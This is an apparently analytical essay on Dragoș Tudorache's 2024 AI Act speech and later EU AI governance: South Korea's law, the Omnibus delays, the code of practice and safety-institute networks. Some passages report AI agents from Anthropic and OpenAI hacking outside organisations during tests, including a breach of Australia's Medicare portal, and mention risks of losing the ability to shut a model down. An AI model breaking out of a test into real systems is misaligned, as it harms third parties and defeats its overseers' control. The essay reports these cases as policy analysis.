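Tudorache used the same image the next day, when he told a press conference that the EU had sent "a signal to the world" to take AI seriously. In the debate, he had said the EU should play on the global scene "not just by making the rules, but also by exporting them", with its "entire diplomatic and political clout" behind the European model. He sounded less forceful to the press, speaking of promoting the model to jurisdictions "that might be interested to follow suit". Kroet reported in *Lawmakers approve AI Act with overwhelming majority* that he wanted to build governance with "like-minded parties".

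The phrase "Brussels effect" covers two ways EU rules can spread. Companies may apply them everywhere because that is easier than running a separate version for Europe, or governments may write similar laws. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI Act could have global impact* (2024) gave the GDPR as the precedent, since Meta and Microsoft had updated their services within two years of it. Tudorache was mainly talking about governments, and that claim can be tested against the record since 2024.

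Mema (2024), in *The EU AI Act*, wrote that the Act might indeed become a model for others, but called this "both good and bad news" because the model includes the exemptions for police, migration and national security. These exemptions could also weaken the EU's authority when it tells other governments how to use AI.

South Korea is the best evidence for Tudorache's case that the Act is a model for the world. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, 22 months after the Strasbourg vote, making the country the second jurisdiction, after the EU, with a comprehensive AI regime, according to Yoo (2026) in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*. The law follows "in the footsteps" of the EU's Act and a Colorado law, writes Eichen in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. Much of it resembles the EU's Act, including special duties for "high-impact"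 uses such as healthcare, transparency rules for generative AI, safety requirements for the most powerful models, and application to foreign companies.

But the Koreans changed a good deal. The three groups of duties that Eichen describes don't include a list of banned uses, which was the top of Tudorache's pyramid. According to AlgeriaTech, the threshold for the most powerful models is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. By the rule of thumb used earlier, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses the Korean threshold at about 1.1 trillion parameters, compared with 111 billion in the EU. The model with 400 billion parameters in the earlier example would therefore be subject to the EU's stricter duties but not South Korea's.

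The penalties differ even more. The maximum Korean fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000. In the EU, a company that uses AI in a banned way can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The US government's International Trade Administration says the South Korean ministry in charge describes its approach as "minimum regulation" and is generally putting off investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm. According to AlgeriaTech, the duties already apply and the ministry can still order corrections.

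So South Korea took the structure of the EU's law and left out much of its force. It also seems to have imported one of the problems, since start-ups there complained that the wording was vague, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026). The government calls its law the world's first comprehensive set of AI rules and has not presented it as a copy. It presumably calls the law the first because all of it took effect while the EU was still phasing in its Act. The resemblance also doesn't show that European diplomacy, the method Tudorache had recommended, had much to do with South Korea's law.

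The United States is the clearest case against him. In March 2024 its main federal measure was an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law. Colorado passed a risk-based law in May 2024, but its legislators postponed it the following year, before it took effect. In May 2024 Nils Rauer, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act clears final vote*, said that the US, China and Britain had taken "recognisably different paths". The US and China build most of the world's leading models, and if they do not adopt Europe's approach to governance, it can reach their developers only through the European market.

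## What he said was unfinished, and what has happened since

In his speech of 12 March 2024, Tudorache called the AI Act "the starting point for a new model of governance built around technology". He said that in the years after the vote the EU would have to put its digital laws into practice, connect its new AI Office with similar bodies abroad, and promote its rules to other countries.

Tudorache did not return to the Parliament elected in June 2024, so he has had no vote on any of this since. Later that year he joined the private office of Stéphane Séjourné, an executive vice-president of the Commission, where the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile* lists him as diplomatic adviser. The Commission enforces the Act's rules on powerful models and proposed the first changes to the law.

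### Putting the law into practice

Tudorache told Parliament that making the EU's new digital laws "work in harmony" would be "the test of our lifetime". The AI Act was one of several digital laws Parliament passed that term, and they overlap. A company that sells a medical device with AI in it may have to satisfy the AI Act, the rules on medical devices and the GDPR, and prove some of the same things more than once.

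On 5 June 2024 he gave a keynote to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, according to IAPP's *Dragoș Tudorache on the passage of the EU AI Act* (2024). Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, spoke in the closing session of the association's AI governance conference that year. According to IAPP's *AIGG 2024* (2024), Clegg complained that regulators treated passing a law as a success in itself, and said the Act's real test was yet to come. Tudorache agreed that the real test was still ahead.

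The test began badly. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are general. For example, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively, but European standards bodies must work out what a developer should build and measure. A developer that follows an approved standard can presume that it complies, and national authorities check compliance. Member states had to appoint those authorities by 2 August 2025, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, but Euronews (2025) reported that many missed the deadline. The standards were also late. From August 2026, companies would have had binding duties with no agreed way to meet them and, in some countries, no authority to ask, much as Voss had predicted in March 2024.

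Support for a delay grew during 2025. Andrews, in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*, reported that member states and the Commission's technology chief had backed the idea at a ministerial meeting. CEPA, a Washington think tank, quoted the head of the AI Office, Lucilla Sioli, insisting that the August 2025 deadline "will stand and be enforced", although officials were drafting relief from later deadlines. Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner who had overseen the Act, thought that reopening it so soon would erode public trust. Voss, who was not enthusiastic about the law, thought that constant talk of rewriting it created uncertainty. Kroet and Genovese (2025), in *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks*, reported that Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote an influential 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness, called in September for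 a pause while the EU assessed the "drawbacks".

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to amend the Act, on 19 November 2025. Niestadt (2026) explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the proposal would have delayed the high-risk duties until six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or similar tools were ready. The duties would have started at the latest on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Computer and Communications Industry Association wanted fixed dates instead, and the final law has them.

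Parliament approved the Omnibus in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament. More than a quarter of the members taking part abstained, compared with 8 percent when Parliament passed the original Act. The Council approved the Omnibus on 29 June, less than five weeks before the high-risk duties would have begun. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists several other changes.

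| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses on the list, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | none | December 2026 |

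Tudorache had promised start-ups the sandboxes in June 2023, so some of them may wait four years.

The industry's case for delay was mostly practical. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) argued that without standards, guidance and working authorities, "compliance is not realistically possible". BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objected that the Commission had promised simplification but proposed deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". The Good Lobby, a campaign group, argued that a delay does not make complicated rules any simpler. Raposo (2026) came to a similar conclusion in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, finding the changes "more cosmetic than real", although Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reported that by July industry was calling the EU's wider deregulation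 drive too slow, while digital-rights groups said it went too far.

DIGITALEUROPE's argument is hard to answer for August 2026, because it would be unfair to fine a company for missing a standard that nobody had finished writing. But governments and standards bodies caused much of the problem, and much of the harm will fall on the people the rules protect. Someone rejected by a biased hiring program must wait another 16 months for the safeguards. The Commission estimated that its proposal would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. Only €68 million to €204 million of that came from the delay. The largest part, €222.75 million, came from ending companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. The Commission did no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature", so there is no matching estimate of what people lose.

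Other parts of the Omnibus are closer to the harmony Tudorache had asked for. The AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery, which has its own safety law. For medical devices, toys, lifts and boats, the Commission can limit the Act where product rules already contain similar AI requirements. The AI Office will supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, except in areas such as policing, border control and finance. That is a step towards the central authority he had wanted since 2022.

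He defended the Act again in May 2026, in a conversation with young Romanians. *Dragoș Tudorache tells young people that artificial intelligence should be viewed with optimism* (Burcă, 2026) quotes him as saying that rules and innovation "are not incompatible". He argued that strict rules on brakes, emissions and seat belts had not stopped carmakers from innovating, and that people board planes because they trust the rules that manufacturers must follow. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that regulation always prevents innovation. But carmakers know which brake tests they have to pass, so the comparison does not answer the narrower complaint from Voss, Hahn and Zenner that companies could not tell what the AI Act required.

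He also said people should feel safer in Europe than in the United States, because algorithms on the European market "come with certain guarantees". His main example was a bank using an algorithm to set the interest rate on a loan. He did not mention the Omnibus. The Act's duties for credit scoring had not yet started, and a month later Parliament voted to postpone them until December 2027, although he had told Parliament in March 2024 that the EU had delivered with "no later".

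The Commission is still working on how the laws fit together, and has started a wider "fitness check" of the combined effect of all its digital rules. In November 2026, Michael McGrath, the commissioner for justice and consumer protection, was still explaining plans to remove duplication. Duball (2026) reported in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* that McGrath insisted simplification "does not mean deregulation".

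### The first test of the rules on powerful models

The Omnibus left the timetable for general-purpose models largely unchanged. Their developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Independent experts drafted the code of practice.

In March 2025, most of the people who had negotiated the Act protested against a draft of that code. Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025), in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, said the draft made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy "entirely voluntary" for the most powerful models. They said this "was never the intention" of the December 2023 deal.

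Their argument depends on separating two steps. The Commission first decides whether a model belongs in the upper tier, based on its capabilities or on its size and reach. If it does, the developer must assess every systemic risk the model may pose, and the Act's definition includes risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. According to the letter, the drafters had applied the test for the first step to the second, and so left out harms that do not depend on exceptional capabilities. An ordinary chatbot can spread illegal content or help somebody manipulate an election if enough people use it. This seems the better reading of the law, since a model can enter the upper tier through its reach alone.

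Hahn and van Sparrentak also signed the letter, but Tudorache did not. The letter was addressed to the Commission, where he worked by then, so the lack of his signature is weak evidence that he disagreed. His remarks in May 2026 suggest some sympathy with it. He recalled that social media companies had signed a voluntary code against terrorist propaganda and "made beautiful promises", and said that ten years later they were still not doing enough.

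The final code came out in July 2025. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reported that Benifei and Michael McNamara, the Irish liberal who later took Tudorache's old role in the Omnibus negotiations, welcomed it as a compromise and a "first level of protection" but worried about how it would be implemented. They did not yet know whether the main developers would sign. Most did, but Meta refused, which is legal because a developer can show in another way that it meets its duties.

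The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, "making Brussels the world's top AI regulator", according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission can now demand documents, test models itself, order changes and impose fines. By mid-October, in the first test of these powers, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

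Anthropic had described four such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

It is not clear that the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The law mostly regulates products, and it exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. A developer could argue that a test inside its own laboratory falls under that exemption. But the Act also requires developers in the upper tier to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. The Commission has a reasonable case that the Act applies if the model was already on sale, or if the test was part of preparing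 it for sale. Its case is much weaker for a model that a company keeps to itself. The 2023 deal had already moved some duties from the use of a system to the earlier stage of the model's release, and these incidents are a good reason to move them earlier still.

### A triangle, then a network

Tudorache's second task was to link the AI Office with its American and British counterparts in a "strategic triangle", and then to build a network around it. He wanted governments to be able to respond together to "unforeseen developments in AI". He called the American and British bodies "equivalent structures", but their legal powers were different. Both were AI safety institutes, which tested models largely with the companies' agreement, whereas the AI Office would be able to demand information and fine a company that refused.

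The network formed quickly and first met in San Francisco in November 2024, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members included the EU, the United States and Britain. Ties among those three, its central members, then weakened. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and a few months later the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more emphasis on national security and competitiveness. In December 2025 the network also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

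The members still compare ways of testing models, which is useful but less than the coordinated response Tudorache had in mind. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Australia had belonged to the network from the start. The network cannot respond to an incident that nobody reports to it, and the EU requires serious incidents to be reported to the Commission, not to every affected country.

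Finland and Norway have since started an initiative for an international monitoring body, which the *EU AI Act Newsletter* covered on 6 October 2026. Such a body would help most if companies had to report to it.

### The Act as "a first answer" to AGI

Near the end of his speech, Tudorache turned to AI more intelligent than a human being, which he called artificial general intelligence "for lack of a better" term. He said it would open up "infinite possibilities" but raise "never before encountered ethical, moral, and yes, even existential questions". He said the Act contained "a first answer to those questions", and that Europe had to be ready to adapt its governance to "quantum leaps" in the technology.

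He did not say which part of the Act he meant. The requirement for human oversight seems relevant, but it applies to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit. It also depends on a person being able to understand and overrule the system, which is least likely when the AI is more intelligent than that person.

The duties on models with systemic risk are a better answer. The Act's introductory passages mention dangers such as models that copy themselves or train other models, and problems of control when a model does not do what people intend. The code of practice is more concrete, requiring developers that sign it to assess the risk that people lose the ability to direct, change or shut down a model, and to decide in advance how much risk they will accept. These duties are a real but modest answer, because nobody needs the EU's permission to train such a model.

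Whether the law can keep up depends on which parts the EU can change without passing a new one. The Commission can adjust the computation threshold and the other criteria for the upper tier, unless Parliament or the Council objects. It can also, as Benifei and his fellow signatories pointed out, put a model that falls below the threshold in that tier, on its own initiative or after a warning from the scientific panel. Experts can revise the code of practice. These powers deal fairly well with a dangerous model that takes little computation to train.

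Tudorache said the negotiators had "deliberately left open" the annex of high-risk uses. The Commission can add uses to it, but only in areas the annex already covers, such as education or employment. The Commission also reviews the list of banned practices every year, but extending that list or creating a new duty for developers requires a new law.

The ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs shows how slow this can be. Such tools were already in use when Parliament passed the Act. In March 2026, McNamara welcomed the proposed ban as something "our citizens expect" (European Parliament, *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*). The ban did not take effect until December 2026, and it would have taken longer if legislators had not been able to attach it to a law already in progress.

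Tudorache closed the debate by answering "absolutely, yes" to the question of whether the Act was secure for the future. He was therefore right about changes that the EU can handle by updating the Act's lists and thresholds, which it can do fairly easily. But a change that nobody had in mind in 2023, such as an agent that breaks out of a laboratory test, may need new legislation. His opening speech, in which he called the Act a first answer and asked for more preparation, was more accurate than his closing answer.

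### The social contract

Tudorache also said that AI would "push us to rethink the social contract", by which he seems to have meant what citizens and their governments owe each other. He named education, labour markets and "the way we conduct warfare", and acknowledged that this work "goes beyond the act itself".

The Act exempts military AI, so it doesn't address war at all. It regulates certain tools used in education and work, such as programs that mark exams or rank job applicants. But these rules concern whether the tools treat people fairly. They don't help people whose occupations disappear, or teachers who no longer know what to teach.

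In *A view from Brussels*, written in the week of the vote, Roccia expected the next Commission to deal with AI in the workplace and take up a separate liability proposal, which would have made it easier for people to claim compensation for harm caused by AI. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the liability proposal. With the Omnibus, it also proposed replacing companies' duty to teach their staff about AI with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage such teaching. Both moves went against the rethinking that Tudorache had called for.

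By May 2026 he sounded more relaxed about the subject. He told the young Romanians that his own children, aged 17 and 14, wondered whether the professions they chose would survive AI, and called such worries healthy. He said earlier technologies had destroyed some jobs and transformed others but had always "created more opportunities than risks", and he expected AI to do the same. He advised his listeners to treat AI as "a tool in your hands", however sophisticated it became.

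This may be sensible advice for a teenager choosing a career, but as a forecast it assumes that AI will resemble earlier technologies. In 2024 Tudorache had told Parliament to prepare for an AI superior to human intelligence because it would raise questions nobody had faced before.
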